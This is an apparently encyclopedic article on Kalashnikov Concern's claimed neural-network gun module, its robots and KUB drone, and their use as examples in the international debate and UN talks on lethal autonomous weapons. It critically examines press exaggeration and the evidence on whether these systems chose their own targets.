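# Kalashnikov Concern's neural-network weapons and the debate over autonomous weapons

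## What did Kalashnikov announce in 2017, and did the gun enter service?

Kalashnikov Concern, the Russian arms manufacturer best known for the AK family of assault rifles, belongs to Rostec, the state corporation that controls much of Russia's defence industry. In July 2017 the company said it had built a fully automated gun mount that used neural networks to identify targets and make decisions. Campaigners and journalists soon cited the announcement as an example of a coming "killer robot". The use of two attack drones from Kalashnikov's subsidiary ZALA Aero, the KUB and the Lancet, in the war in Ukraine later raised the same question of how much of an attack the machine carries out without a person. Kalashnikov exhibited the gun and promised serial production for 2018, but little evidence about it ever appeared and no sale is known.

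The company took its present form in 2013. According to Rostec's *The aim is to boost the civilian-oriented production segment*, the company's predecessor, Izhmash, had come close to bankruptcy, with wages up to six months late, before Rostec reorganised it and brought in private investors, who took 49 percent. One of the larger investors, Alexei Krivoruchko, became director general in January 2014. Under him, the firm looked for products to sell besides combat rifles. In a 2017 interview with TASS, the Russian state news agency, he talked about drones, gunboats, a 20-tonne robot and video games. Sergey Denisentsev, a researcher quoted in Defense One's *Russian Weapons Maker To Build AI-Directed Guns*, thought Russian arms makers needed new niches such as robots, and that these would take "strong promotional effort" because buyers do not always see why they need a new technology. The company's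 statements about its gun may therefore have been partly promotional.

### Gun mounts, neural networks and the steps of an attack

A combat module is a powered gun mount with cameras and a fire-control computer. Armies fit these mounts to vehicles or fixed posts, and a soldier normally fires them by remote control, using a screen and joystick from under armour or some distance away. The computer in an ordinary mount works out how far to raise the barrel for a given range, and gyroscopes keep the gun steady while the vehicle moves, neither of which requires a neural network.

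A neural network is a program that learns from examples. To make one for a gun camera, engineers collect thousands of images and mark the people and vehicles in each. During training, the program adjusts its internal numbers until its output matches the marks. C4ISRNET (2018), an American military-technology site, gives the example of a program that is trained on pictures with and without street signs and can then sort new pictures the same way. The gun's network can draw a box around an object in a new frame and attach a label and a score, such as "person, 0.93". The score measures how closely the object resembles the training images, so a network trained on men standing in summer fields may do badly with men crawling through snow. The label "person" doesn't indicate whose side the person is on.

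Every attack follows what specialists call a targeting sequence, in which a person or machine searches an area, detects an object, identifies it, selects it as a target, decides to attack, and guides the weapon onto it. Under plain remote control, a person does all of this, with a computer helping to aim. With a target lock, the person picks an object on the screen and the machine tracks it automatically, taking over only the last step. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

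The US Defense Department applies the same test, which is whether the weapon itself selects and engages targets, however simple or sophisticated its software. *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that heat-seeking missiles have processed thermal images for decades without modern neural networks. A motion sensor wired to a machine gun would be an autonomous weapon with hardly any software, though it would be too dangerous to leave switched on near a road. A neural network might add the ability to tell a person from a deer or a truck reliably enough for an army to consider leaving the gun unattended.

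### The statements of summer 2017

The first statement came on 5 July 2017 from Sofiya Ivanova, Kalashnikov's director for communications. TASS's short item *Kalashnikov gunmaker develops combat module based on artificial intelligence* reports that the company had developed a fully automated module with neural networks that "enable it to identify targets and make decisions". It quotes Ivanova directly only on the company's plans to release a range of neural-network products soon and to show the module at Army-2017, an arms show outside Moscow that August. The widely repeated phrase about making decisions is therefore the agency's paraphrase, and it does not specify the decisions, which could range from choosing which object to outline on an operator's screen to opening fire.

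News outlets differed on what weapon appeared in the company photograph that accompanied the news. Defense One described a turret weapon firing rounds of about 25 mm, which would make it a light cannon, while VICE News identified it as one of Kalashnikov's PK machine guns, a 7.62 mm infantry weapon. Defense One asked the company for comment but got no answer before publication. VICE could not establish when production would start or whether anyone wanted to buy the weapon.

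In an August interview with TASS, director general Krivoruchko said he hoped serial production would begin the next year, the trade site DefenseMirror reported in *Kalashnikov To Begin Production Of Combat Module Using Neural Network Technologies* (2017). He also said the module would fit on any equipment. "We cannot demonstrate openly everything," he said, but he gave an assurance that the technology was in successful use. He did not say who was using it, or for what. Arms makers ordinarily withhold details for reasons of secrecy, but without those details his assurance is weak evidence.

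Within days the hope had become a schedule, with TASS's *Russian defense chief tests new neural network-based combat module* (2017) reporting that the module would go into serial production in 2018. The article also reports that on 22 August Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, visited the company's pavilion at Army-2017 and tested the module along with a new machine gun, the RPK-16. It gives no details of the test, so it is unclear, for example, whether Shoigu fired live rounds, steered the mount by hand or watched it pick out objects on a screen.

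At the same show, Vladimir Dmitriev, the deputy general director for marketing and sales, went further than Ivanova. He said that once the system has recognised a potential target, the neural network "can make a decision on how to act". The Truth About Guns, an American firearms blog, published the remark with a demonstration video and added that the turret could run remotely or independently. The blog interpreted the remark to mean that the turret could shoot with no human involved. Dmitriev may have meant this, but he did not say so explicitly.

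### The station on the Soratnik robot

A much fuller description followed in 2018, when Kalashnikov showed an automatic gun station mounted on Soratnik, its tracked robot, at the Army-2018 show. A video came with it on the company's own portal, Kalashnikov Media, according to Báo Nghệ An's *Russian Kalashnikov Concern Introduces Combat Module Using Artificial Intelligence*, a reprint from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Army Recognition, a defence-news site, carried the longest version of the text. In it the station works like this:

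1. It scans a sector with optics that cover two spectral bands, so that it can work at night and in poor visibility.
2. It recognises threatening objects and labels each one as a person or a machine.
3. It ranks them in the order in which it will hit them.
4. It hands the target to an automatic tracker and sets the number of shots that will guarantee destruction.
5. It opens fire.

The text describes a station that ignores objects that pose no danger, such as animals. It states explicitly that the station can work without a human operator, and lists this as an advantage, since machines do not tire or lose concentration. Several stations could be networked to guard a perimeter. The description covers every step of the targeting sequence, and a gun that really did all this would be an autonomous weapon by the Defense Department's test.

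A Russia Beyond article, reposted by RUSSOFT as *Russian AI robots and acoustic military tech* (2018), reports the company's claim that the station has a pre-installed database of targets' appearance, movement and heat, which self-learning algorithms keep expanding. To illustrate how the gun ranks targets, the article says it might engage an armoured personnel carrier carrying a dozen fighters before single soldiers. It describes the weapon as a 12.7 mm machine gun, whereas reporters had read two other calibres off the 2017 photograph. Army Recognition describes the artificial intelligence as compatible with all of Kalashnikov's combat modules, so the reported calibres may differ because the new product was a control system that could be fitted to different guns.

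The second step in the description is the difficult one. A camera image can be enough to identify a person, but judging whether that person is threatening takes some further rule, which the company never explained. On a fenced perimeter at night, the rule could be as crude as treating anyone inside the wire as an intruder, which would suit the guard duty the company had in mind. In a village, the same rule would make targets of farmers, and nothing in the published text covers a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender. The self-learning database raises a separate difficulty, because if the system keeps changing after its trials, the results no longer fully apply to it.

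The station could also run as an ordinary remote-controlled mount. In that mode the software recognised, highlighted and tracked targets and calculated the ballistics, and the operator fired. Russia Beyond reported that the operator could also switch the artificial intelligence off. The station could therefore be used as anything from a modest aid for a gunner to a weapon that kills unattended, and a video of the gun turning and hitting a target would look much the same in either case.

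Kalashnikov published no error rates, test conditions or account of the training images. That information is needed to judge whether the unattended mode was usable. In a hypothetical case, a station on a quiet perimeter examines 2,000 moving objects a week, nearly all of them animals, guards and blown branches. Even if it mislabeled only one in 500, the gun would aim at four wrong objects every week.

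In 2018, shortly after Kalashnikov told an industry conference about its progress in machine learning, C4ISRNET asked Samuel Bendett for an assessment. Bendett, who studies Russian unmanned systems at the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, regarded self-learning as new for Russian weapons and thought it might well appear on the company's turrets and unmanned vehicles. But he said the "real proof" would be public testing and evaluation by the Russian defence ministry, and that practical examples would show more than announcements. This seems the right standard, because a ministry that has to use a weapon has reasons to look for its faults that the maker's marketing department lacks. Shoigu's visit to the pavilion does not meet that standard, and as late as October 2018 Russia Beyond reported that the manufacturer was still doing the testing.

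In a 2019 article, two Russian specialists on armed ground robots wrote that only a human, working by remote control, was trusted with the decision to open fire. Thomas (2021) cites the article in *Russian Robotics*, a survey written for the US Army, and judges that full autonomy was a goal Russian robotics had not yet reached.

### Soratnik, the 20-tonne robot and Igorek

Soratnik was a real vehicle that Kalashnikov developed at the defence ministry's request and first showed in 2016. TASS's *Russia tests robotic strike vehicle in conditions close to real combat* describes an armoured tracked vehicle of up to seven tonnes for reconnaissance, patrol, guarding facilities and clearing mines, with a top speed of 40 km/h and three control modes. An operator could drive it from up to 10 km away with a clear radio path. It could carry machine guns, a grenade launcher or anti-tank missiles, and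 TASS again said its combat module could find, track and destroy targets on its own.

In January 2018 the company announced that Soratnik had passed trials in conditions "maximally close" to real combat, at temperatures above 30 degrees Celsius. A YouTube video placed those trials in Syria, but the company's statement did not. The National Interest's *Russia Tests New "Unmanned Ground Combat Vehicle" in Near Combat Conditions* (2018) found no hard evidence that Russia had tried any but fairly basic ground robots in actual combat. Interfax (2019) listed the robots that the defence ministry had reported using in Syria, naming the Uran-6 and Uran-9, from other makers, but not Soratnik.

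Soratnik did not go into production either. Bendett wrote in The National Interest's *Russia's Unmanned Systems Are on the Move* (2017) that Kalashnikov meant it as a test-bed for later vehicles. Kalashnikov confirmed in March 2018 that there would be no serial production, though other robots might reuse the design, according to Interfax's *Shoigu announces plans to begin serial production of combat robots in 2018* (2018). The company had already made this decision when Soratnik carried the AI gun station at Army-2018.

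The 20-tonne reconnaissance and attack robot was the obvious successor. Krivoruchko told TASS in May 2017 that it would be tested in 2018, and promised to show it publicly before the end of 2017, but the company did not show it at Army-2017. In Army Recognition's *First tests of Soratnik robot made by Kalashnikov* (2017), almost the only technical detail he gave was that "the system can move". Interfax's 2019 survey of combat robots developed for the army includes Soratnik but no heavier Kalashnikov machine.

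Igorek got far more attention, though it deserves less. Kalashnikov showed the gold-coloured walking machine, about four metres tall and 4.5 tonnes by the company's figures, at Army-2018, and it was reported around the world as a killer robot. The company did not claim it was autonomous. Army Recognition's *Russian Company Kalashnikov presents concept of engineer robot at Army-2018* (2018) quotes the company describing a concept for a "controlled" upright moving system, and Daily Pakistan (2018) noted a cabin behind the glass where people could sit and operate it. The Moscow Times reported suspicions that it had no moving parts, and TWZ's *Russia Proved How Stupid Western Media Is At Defense Reporting* dismissed it as a cheap mock-up meant to attract attention.

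### What became of the module

The 2018 production date passed without any announced delivery. In April 2019 Slijper, Beck and Kayser (2019) surveyed military artificial intelligence in seven countries for PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns for human control over weapons. According to EWDN's *AI arms race is starting, states and private companies should stop it*, they recalled the 2017 announcement and found that a combat module using a neural network did not appear to be on the market. The finding carries some weight because PAX had every reason to highlight such a weapon, although the survey would not have detected a secret purchase by the Russian state. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, CSIS still described the module only as something the company had talked about "seeking to develop". No contract, delivery or combat use of it has surfaced since.

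Kalashnikov now has a gun turret with artificial intelligence, the Kalitka, and Russian forces use it. Lenta.ru's *Точность российской «Калитки» с ИИ оценили* (2026) describes it as a means of protecting positions from drones. According to Verpeta's *Соловьёв показал кадры российской турели с ИИ "Калитка"* (2026), a National Guard soldier showed the turret on Russian television in October 2026 and called it semi-automatic. The soldier said that the software corrects the aim so that about ten shots are enough, that the operator "fully controls" the device, and that it has a link to a radar. Kazakov's *Умную турель "Калитка" показали в условиях, близких к боевым* (2026) reports that a week later the company demonstrated a version called Kalitka-KA on a range, where it shot down two kinds of drone at 150 metres with a few short bursts.

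Neither account connects the Kalitka with the 2017 module, but Kalashnikov had already claimed that the earlier module could do the same task. The 2018 descriptions listed air and sea targets as well as people and vehicles on the ground, and Russia Beyond called the module highly effective against small drones. Identifying small aircraft at short range is easier than telling people on the ground apart, although a turret still has to avoid shooting its own side's drones. The wider market has also moved towards guarding fixed sites. In November 2026 Uralvagonzavod, the tank maker that also belongs to Rostec, announced an AI combat module for industrial and energy facilities, according to Kommersant's *Уралвагонзавод разработал боевой модуль с ИИ для защиты объектов ТЭК* (2026).

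Kalashnikov has so far only promised smart weapons for infantry. In August 2026 Alan Lushnikov, who now heads the company, described a "smart sight" that would recognise, identify and track targets, including small low-flying drones. Lenta.ru's *В России разработают «умный прицел» с ИИ* (2026) reports that engineers were still working on its speed, weight and software, and that the state could have rifles fitted with it once development ended, if there was "corresponding interest". The company had talked about smart infantry weapons since at least September 2021, when it told the defence publisher Janes about a kit for firearms that would manage target data, as Fediushko reported in *Kalashnikov developing ‘smart' weapons for infantry*.

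A fire-control patent that became public in January 2025 gives some idea of the mechanism. RT en Español's *Kalásnikov desarrolla una mira inteligente dotada de IA para armas de infantería* (2026) describes an image-recognition module that compares the image from the sight with a preset library of targets, while a rangefinder, a small weather station and a ballistic computer work out the shot. The trigger is electric and can respond to electronic commands. Such a rifle would detect and identify targets and do part of the aiming. The soldier would still carry and point it, but the software could in principle choose when to fire. Kondratyeva's *Лушников пообещал, что технология ИИ будет даже в автомате* (2026) reports that Lushnikov said on 2 November 2026 that artificial intelligence was already in many of the company's products. It was not yet in the assault rifle, he added, "but it will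 be".

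## How did the announcement become an example in the debate over killer robots?

The name Kalashnikov entered the debate over autonomous weapons two years before the company announced its gun. In 2015, artificial intelligence researchers published an open letter against such weapons. Nearly 4,000 specialists signed it, according to Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), an essay by Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief. The signatories wrote that if any major military power pushed ahead, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable", and autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They were referring to the rifle, a cheap weapon that has spread to armies and militias worldwide. VICE News quoted that sentence from the letter in its story when the rifle's manufacturer announced a neural-network gun in July 2017.

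The news also came during a gap in diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons. States had discussed them since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular arms, and in December 2016 they set up a formal group of government experts. The group's first meeting, planned for April 2017, was postponed to August. The convention's president then cancelled it because member states, above all Brazil, had not paid their dues (Wareham, 2017, *Report on Activities*).

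That August, 116 leading figures in robotics and AI sent the UN a second open letter. They called lethal autonomous weapons a coming "third revolution in warfare" and urged governments to double their efforts at the next meeting. The experts finally met in Geneva on 13–17 November 2017, with 86 countries taking part. Journalists covering the subject that autumn could cite the Kalashnikov module, a recent example with a famous name. NewsClick's *As Lethal Autonomous Weapons Loom Large, Experts Call for Human Intervention* (2017), an Indian report on a panel held before the talks, opens with the module.

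### How the claim grew in the press

TASS quoted two sentences from Sofiya Ivanova, in which she promised only a range of neural-network products and a showing of the "fully automated" module. The phrase about identifying targets and making decisions was the agency's paraphrase. Neither the quotation nor the paraphrase mentions shooting, learning or drones, but the press soon mentioned all three.

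Defense One reported that Ivanova had told TASS of a module that can "identify and shoot at its targets". Shooting is one possible reading of "make decisions", but it goes beyond the words TASS published. The same article gave a reason for caution about Russian robot stories. In 2016 the state outlet Sputnik had reported that Syrian forces killed 70 fighters with the help of drones and armed robots. Aric Toler of Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, found that Sputnik had only rephrased a crude, fake blog entry.

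VICE misdescribed the gun mount as a "range of autonomous combat drones" that might operate entirely independently. New Atlas' *Kalashnikov's new autonomous weapons and the "Terminator conundrum"* described the promised range of neural-network products as combat robots and said Russia was about to demonstrate them. The article later acknowledged that the company's statement was too brief to make clear what it had made. Its picture captions were more cautious, noting that nobody had yet demonstrated the autonomy and that the weapons seemed to have human controls.

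The idea that the guns would learn probably came from the usual description of neural networks. The Express Tribune's *Makers of AK-47 assault rifle develops killer AI machines* added "learn" between identifying targets and making decisions. Task & Purpose's *The Company Behind The AK-47 Is Developing An Autonomous Gun System* went furthest, describing "robot guns that learn and kill all on their own". But engineers normally train a network before the product ships, and it then stays fixed until somebody updates it. A gun that kept learning at the front would be less predictable. Kalashnikov did not claim a self-learning database until 2018.

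By October, NewsClick had replaced "fully automated" with "fully autonomous". The change matters because engineers often use "automated" for a machine that follows fixed rules and "autonomous" for one that chooses its own course of action. *Slippery Slope*, a PAX report on the arms industry (Slijper, 2019), notes that some manufacturers have used each word where the other would be more accurate. Ivanova's "fully automated" could therefore describe either kind of machine.

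None of these articles cites a test of the gun or an interview with the company beyond what TASS had carried. Campaigners picked up the story just as quickly. On 12 July Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who had signed the 2015 letter, tweeted "KILLER ROBOT coming soon for Russia" to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and VICE included the tweet in its article.

### The contrast with American policy

Defense One also framed the story politically, contrasting Russia's "willingness to embrace lethal autonomy" with a 2012 Pentagon directive that, by its account, forbade machines to take lethal action unless a human operator supervised them. It quoted Bob Work, then deputy defense secretary, who argued in 2015 that authoritarian regimes distrust people and so "naturally gravitate toward totally automated solutions". New Atlas described a stricter American rule, under which a human must approve each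 lethal engagement beforehand. Supervision alone would let a gun choose its own targets while a human watched and could step in to stop it.

Directive 3000.09 contains neither prohibition. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Kane reports that US diplomats also preferred this phrase in Geneva in 2016. The directive did not rule out weapons that selected and attacked people by themselves, though these would have needed special approval from senior officials. Kane also recalls that at the 2015 talks only Israel and the United States explicitly kept open the option of acquiring fully autonomous weapons. Defense One compared a Russian company's sales language with a generous reading of American policy, which made the two countries look further apart than they were.

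### What campaigners did with the module

Campaigners made less use of the module in their formal documents than the press coverage would suggest. In 2017, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition founded in 2012. Her statement for the campaign at the November talks names no particular weapon. Neither her account of the negotiations nor the campaign's review of the year, *2017* (2017), mentions the module. The review, which calls 2017 a "lost year" for diplomacy, focuses on the August letter, the cancelled meetings and *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film that the campaign screened for delegates and that had more than two million views.

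PAX, a co-founder of the coalition, did name the module in *The State of AI*, a 2019 survey by Slijper and colleagues. The survey aims to show that an AI arms race is "in its infancy" and uses the module as one of its Russian examples, with the caveat that none seemed to be on the market. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that funded *Slaughterbots*, lists the 2017 announcement in almost the same words, as an example of Russia's cooperation with private companies, but omits the caveat.

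Seven months later, PAX's evidence against Kalashnikov had changed. For *Slippery Slope*, Slijper surveyed 50 arms makers and ranked them by three questions:

- Does the company develop technology relevant to lethal autonomous weapons?
- Does it work on increasingly autonomous weapons?
- Has it committed itself not to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons?

Four companies were rated "best practice", 16 "medium concern" and 30 "high concern". Rostec was in the last group, along with Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Raytheon. Its entry, which covers Kalashnikov and Uralvagonzavod, lists the KUB and Lancet loitering munitions, the Uran-9 ground robot and an unmanned T-72 tank, but not the neural-network module. Loitering munitions are drones that carry a warhead and can circle an area before diving into a target. Slijper thought them especially likely to become fully autonomous.

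The report rated a company "high concern" if it worked on relevant technology and did not give a meaningful answer to the survey. Only 11 of the 50 companies responded at all, and Slijper also found Russian companies hard to assess and contact. Rostec's rating therefore reflects its failure to respond as well as its weapons, and Slijper expressly drew no conclusions about how autonomous any of the listed products were. The report also wrongly names Kalashnikov as the producer of the Uran robots, which other companies made.

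### Does a sales announcement show an arms race?

The best argument for taking the announcement seriously is that if governments wait for proof that a weapon works, the proof may well come from its use in a war, after armies have paid for it and planned around it. In 1995 the CCW's members banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had fully developed them, and Kane reports that critics cited this precedent when France and Germany called a ban on autonomous weapons premature in 2017. Arun Mohan Sukumar, an Indian policy researcher on the panel that NewsClick covered, expected international rules only after a "scary" event involving such weapons.

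Stated intent is also some evidence. A company that advertises a gun able to work without an operator presumably expects that some army would want one. The campaign's own argument in Geneva was about the intentions of governments. Many governments had said that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and had promised not to acquire them, and Wareham answered that "policy can expire, be overridden, and replaced". Her case for a treaty did not depend on Kalashnikov's announcement.

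The claim that there is an arms race depends on what states are building and buying, and a manufacturer's sales claim is poor evidence of that. Slijper describes how arms makers for years treated "fully autonomous" as a selling point, and how many began to mention a "human in the loop" once the public debate had started. Manufacturers evidently adjust these words to their audience, and can do so without changing the weapon. Repeating such a claim as fact also gives the seller free publicity.

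Campaigners who cite the unverified gun as proof of an arms race also risk adding to the perception of one. Task & Purpose concluded from the module and similar reports that Russian arms makers appeared to be "leapfrogging" the Pentagon, and advised American planners to reconsider their priorities soon. New Atlas repeated an argument from an essay co-written by a retired US Army colonel: robots that must wait for human approval react more slowly than fully autonomous ones, and the enemy could hack their communications link. A reader who accepts both points has a reason to drop human approval in response to a weapon that nobody outside Russia had seen working. *Slippery Slope* itself quotes a warning that "the perception of a race" will make everyone hurry to deploy unsafe systems.

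The announcement drew attention even though better-documented examples were available in 2017, several of them from countries with a friendlier image. Slijper cites the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies arms and conflict, on the British-made Dual-Mode Brimstone missile. Operators can assign the missile an area instead of a specific target, and it then looks for objects that match a preset type. SIPRI considered it the only guided munition then in operation that could select its own targets. Slijper's table also includes the Super aEgis II, an automated border gun from South Korea that resembles the Kalashnikov module much more closely than Brimstone does.

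The announcement suggests only that a large arms maker saw a market for guns that fire without an operator. PAX's later list of loitering munitions from many countries is much better evidence of competition. PAX's *The State of AI* treated the module fairly because it reported the announcement and the absence of a product together.

### Russia's position and the talks in 2026

In its working paper for the November 2017 meeting, Russia wrote that most states agreed on "the inadmissibility of loss of meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. Wareham quoted the line back to the delegates with approval. Russia still opposed a ban, and along with Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States, it strongly resisted even discussing a political commitment, which would not have been legally binding. A government can hold both positions if it believes the existing law of war is enough, but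 together they meant that Russia's acceptance of human control created no new obligation for Kalashnikov or anyone else.

The CCW decides by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal, which favours states that want no new obligation. Kane predicted in 2018 that opponents would fight any move to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority.

At the Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates talked informally. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, and about 100 states wanted those rules to be legally binding, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional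 guidelines. Two EU diplomats also named the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel as resisting binding rules (Stanciuc, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, 2026).

Delegates spent the last night of the talks arguing over individual words. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a draft-by-draft account from the side of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft on the screen would have had states "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. By half past three, the draft had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

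The agreed text commits states to developing an instrument by consensus but leaves open whether it will be legally binding. A group of experts is to report back in 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be seen as falling short. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start in 2026.

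Løvold and some former military officials now want willing states to look for another forum, where they could write a treaty without Russia's consent, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty would not bind Russia or the companies that arm it unless Russia joined.

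## Did the KUB drone found in Kyiv choose its own targets?

No public evidence shows that the KUB-BLA drones found in Kyiv chose their own targets, and their maker's published information about the guidance suggests that a person picked each one. The KUB-BLA is a small loitering munition from ZALA Aero, Kalashnikov's drone subsidiary. Some sources write KUB as KYB. Photographs of crashed KUBs in Kyiv appeared online in March 2022, within weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion, and several news outlets reported that a drone able to identify its own targets had reached the battlefield.

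Kalashnikov first showed the KUB in February 2019 at IDEX, an arms fair in Abu Dhabi. The drone has a wingspan of about 1.2 metres, carries a 3 kg warhead and can fly for 30 minutes at up to 130 km/h. Rostec's *Kalashnikov Concern Created KYB-UAV, a New High-Precision Unmanned Attack Complex* (2019) does not mention artificial intelligence. It lists two ways of aiming the drone, the first of which is to enter the target's coordinates by hand.

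English versions of the company's statement describe the second way differently. In Rostec's, the drone delivers its load "to the image from the guidance target load", which could mean that it looks for something resembling a stored picture. In Defence Blog's *Kalashnikov promotes its 'suicide drone' in the MENA region* (2019), the coordinates are "acquired from payload targeting image", which suggests that the drone flies to a point marked in a picture from its own camera. Neither version specifies whether a person or a program marks the point.

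### The crashes in Kyiv and the news stories

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) dates what may be the first reported sighting of a KUB in Ukraine to 12 March 2022, when one came down over a tall building in Podil, a historic district of central Kyiv, and set the roof on fire. Ukrainian officials reported that it carried a kilogram of explosives with metal ball bearings. Over the next eleven days, photographs appeared of other KUBs, some of which had apparently failed to explode. *A.I. drones used in the Ukraine war raise fears of killer robots* (Kahn, 2022) describes one lying belly-up on a street with its nose crushed and propeller twisted. Such photographs can identify the model, but they cannot show what software was on board or how the crew had aimed it.

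WIRED's *Russia's Killer Drone in Ukraine Raises Fears About AI in Warfare* (2022) opened by describing a drone that "boasts the ability to identify targets using artificial intelligence". As evidence, it quoted promotional material from ZALA Aero about "intelligent detection and recognition of objects by class and type in real time". Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher affiliated with an American terrorism research consortium, told the magazine that killer robot technology "is here, and it's being used".

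According to the same article, it was unclear whether the drone had operated this way in Ukraine. It also quoted sceptics, including Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania, who said that the autonomy advertised for such drones often only corrects the flight towards a target that a human has identified. Bendett doubted that Russia would release a highly autonomous drone into such confusion, because he did not see how a drone could make sense of events if soldiers on the ground could not.

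The promotional words that WIRED quoted closely match ZALA Aero's *New Technology Based on Artificial Intelligence AIVI* (2019). AIVI, short for Artificial Intelligence Visual Identification, is image-recognition software for drones, and the announcement does not mention the KUB. WIRED wrote that ZALA Aero had first demonstrated the KUB at a Russian air show in 2019. The KUB debuted in Abu Dhabi, but TASS's *MAKS 2019* (2019) reports that ZALA Aero presented AIVI at a Russian air show in August 2019. WIRED seems to have combined the publicity for two products.

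Kallenborn (2022), in *Russia may have used a killer robot in Ukraine. Now what?*, credited the claim to PAX, which had cited the defence publisher Jane's. He concluded that analysts "appear to have spotted a killer robot on the battlefield", although the photographs showed only a crumpled airframe.

Other outlets dropped or buried WIRED's caveat:

- Neowin's *AI in warfare*, which relied on the British tabloid the Daily Star, reported that the drone did not need a human operator and that its target might have been President Volodymyr Zelenskyy.
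- Futurism's *Is Russia using "killer robots" to neutralize its targets?* began with drones that use artificial intelligence to identify targets, and raised the doubt only further down.
- Scientific American's *AI-Influenced Weapons Need Better Regulation*, an opinion piece, stated as fact that the KUB could identify targets using AI.

Army Technology, a trade site, also lists AIVI as part of the KUB. Its profile repeats the claim that AIVI increases the area covered in one flight sixtyfold, a figure that ZALA Aero had given for aerial monitoring.

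### Allen's case against the AI claim

Gregory Allen, who then directed the AI governance project at CSIS, responded to these stories in May 2022. He accepted that the KUB might have received an AI upgrade before the invasion but gave four reasons for doubting it.

**The AIVI announcement does not mention the KUB.** Allen noted this, and also wrote that the announcement never mentions military uses and describes drones for industry and farming. That description makes the uses sound too innocent. ZALA Aero's own version does not mention farming. It lists aerial reconnaissance first, followed by rescue work, searching for people in dense vegetation or populated areas, and environmental monitoring. Software that can find people under trees has obvious military value.

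AIVI's design is a better reason to doubt the connection. The system combines several cameras to look in every direction, recognises more than 1,000 objects at once and produces very large aerial photographs. This suits a survey drone that returns from its flights. On a KUB, the extra cameras would use up part of the 3 kg payload and would be destroyed in every attack. ZALA Aero could have fitted a reduced version, but nothing it published suggests that it did.

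**The image phrase could mean that an operator picks the target from video,** as with many loitering munitions. Allen noted that a Rostec executive had called the KUB a "domestic analogue" of the Orbiter 1K, an Israeli drone that looks much like it. The Orbiter's operators select a target in the video, and the drone then stays locked on and steers itself to the target. If the KUB works the same way, a person selects the target and decides to attack, and the machine only guides the weapon.

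The explanation is plausible, but the comparison with the Orbiter does little to support it. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists the Orbiter 1K with a wingspan of 2.9 metres and a flight time of two and a half hours, and the KUB with a wingspan of 1.2 metres and a flight time of half an hour. Drones of such different sizes do not necessarily share a control system, and an executive who calls one the analogue of the other may only mean that they do the same job.

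Allen thought it unlikely that Kalashnikov would keep quiet about AI targeting in the KUB, because the company had promoted the drone heavily, boasted of its use in Ukraine and talked openly about its neural-network gun. The strength of this argument from silence depends on how likely Kalashnikov was to advertise such a feature. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the KUB had AI targeting. If the company had an 80 percent chance of advertising it, its silence lowers that estimate to about 8 percent. If the chance of advertising was only 40 percent, the estimate falls to about 20 percent.

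There are reasons for both estimates. Some arms makers now play down autonomy. The Turkish company STM had advertised "autonomous and manual modes" for its Kargu-2 drone, but after a UN report in 2021 described the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon, STM's material stressed that the operator fully performs the strike, as Bode and Watts recount. Kalashnikov, however, advertised the Lancet, the KUB's sister drone, as able to find and hit a target autonomously. It probably would have advertised the same ability for the KUB if the drone had it, so its silence is some evidence that the KUB did not.

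The argument that Russia lacked the training images was weaker than it looks, even in 2022. Armies rarely get close-up pictures of an enemy's equipment in peacetime, and satellite photographs are no use for training a drone to recognise vehicles from a few hundred metres away. But Ukraine's army still relied largely on Soviet-designed vehicles, and Russia had plenty of its own to photograph. A program trained on those photographs could have recognised a T-72 tank, though it would have had trouble telling a Ukrainian one from a Russian one.

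Allen himself expected the shortage of images to ease, because Western equipment in Ukraine gave Russia its best chance yet to collect them. He also quoted an unnamed Russian military source on plans for a digital catalogue of NATO vehicles that drones could use to recognise them. Ukraine has since shown that wartime data can be put to use. Its Ministry of Defence reports in *Smart weapons* that more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision are already striking targets, with a human operator making the final decision. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes Russia and Ukraine as racing to field such drones. A lack of images is therefore no longer a good reason to doubt claims about new Russian drones.

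### What the catalogue of loitering munitions adds

Tom Watts of Royal Holloway, University of London, and Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark compiled their catalogue of 24 loitering munitions from brochures, press reports and social media. They had not seen the weapons tested, and they describe the entries as indicative. They agree with Allen that it is unclear whether ZALA Aero ever built AIVI into the KUB. They cite his article for part of this, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

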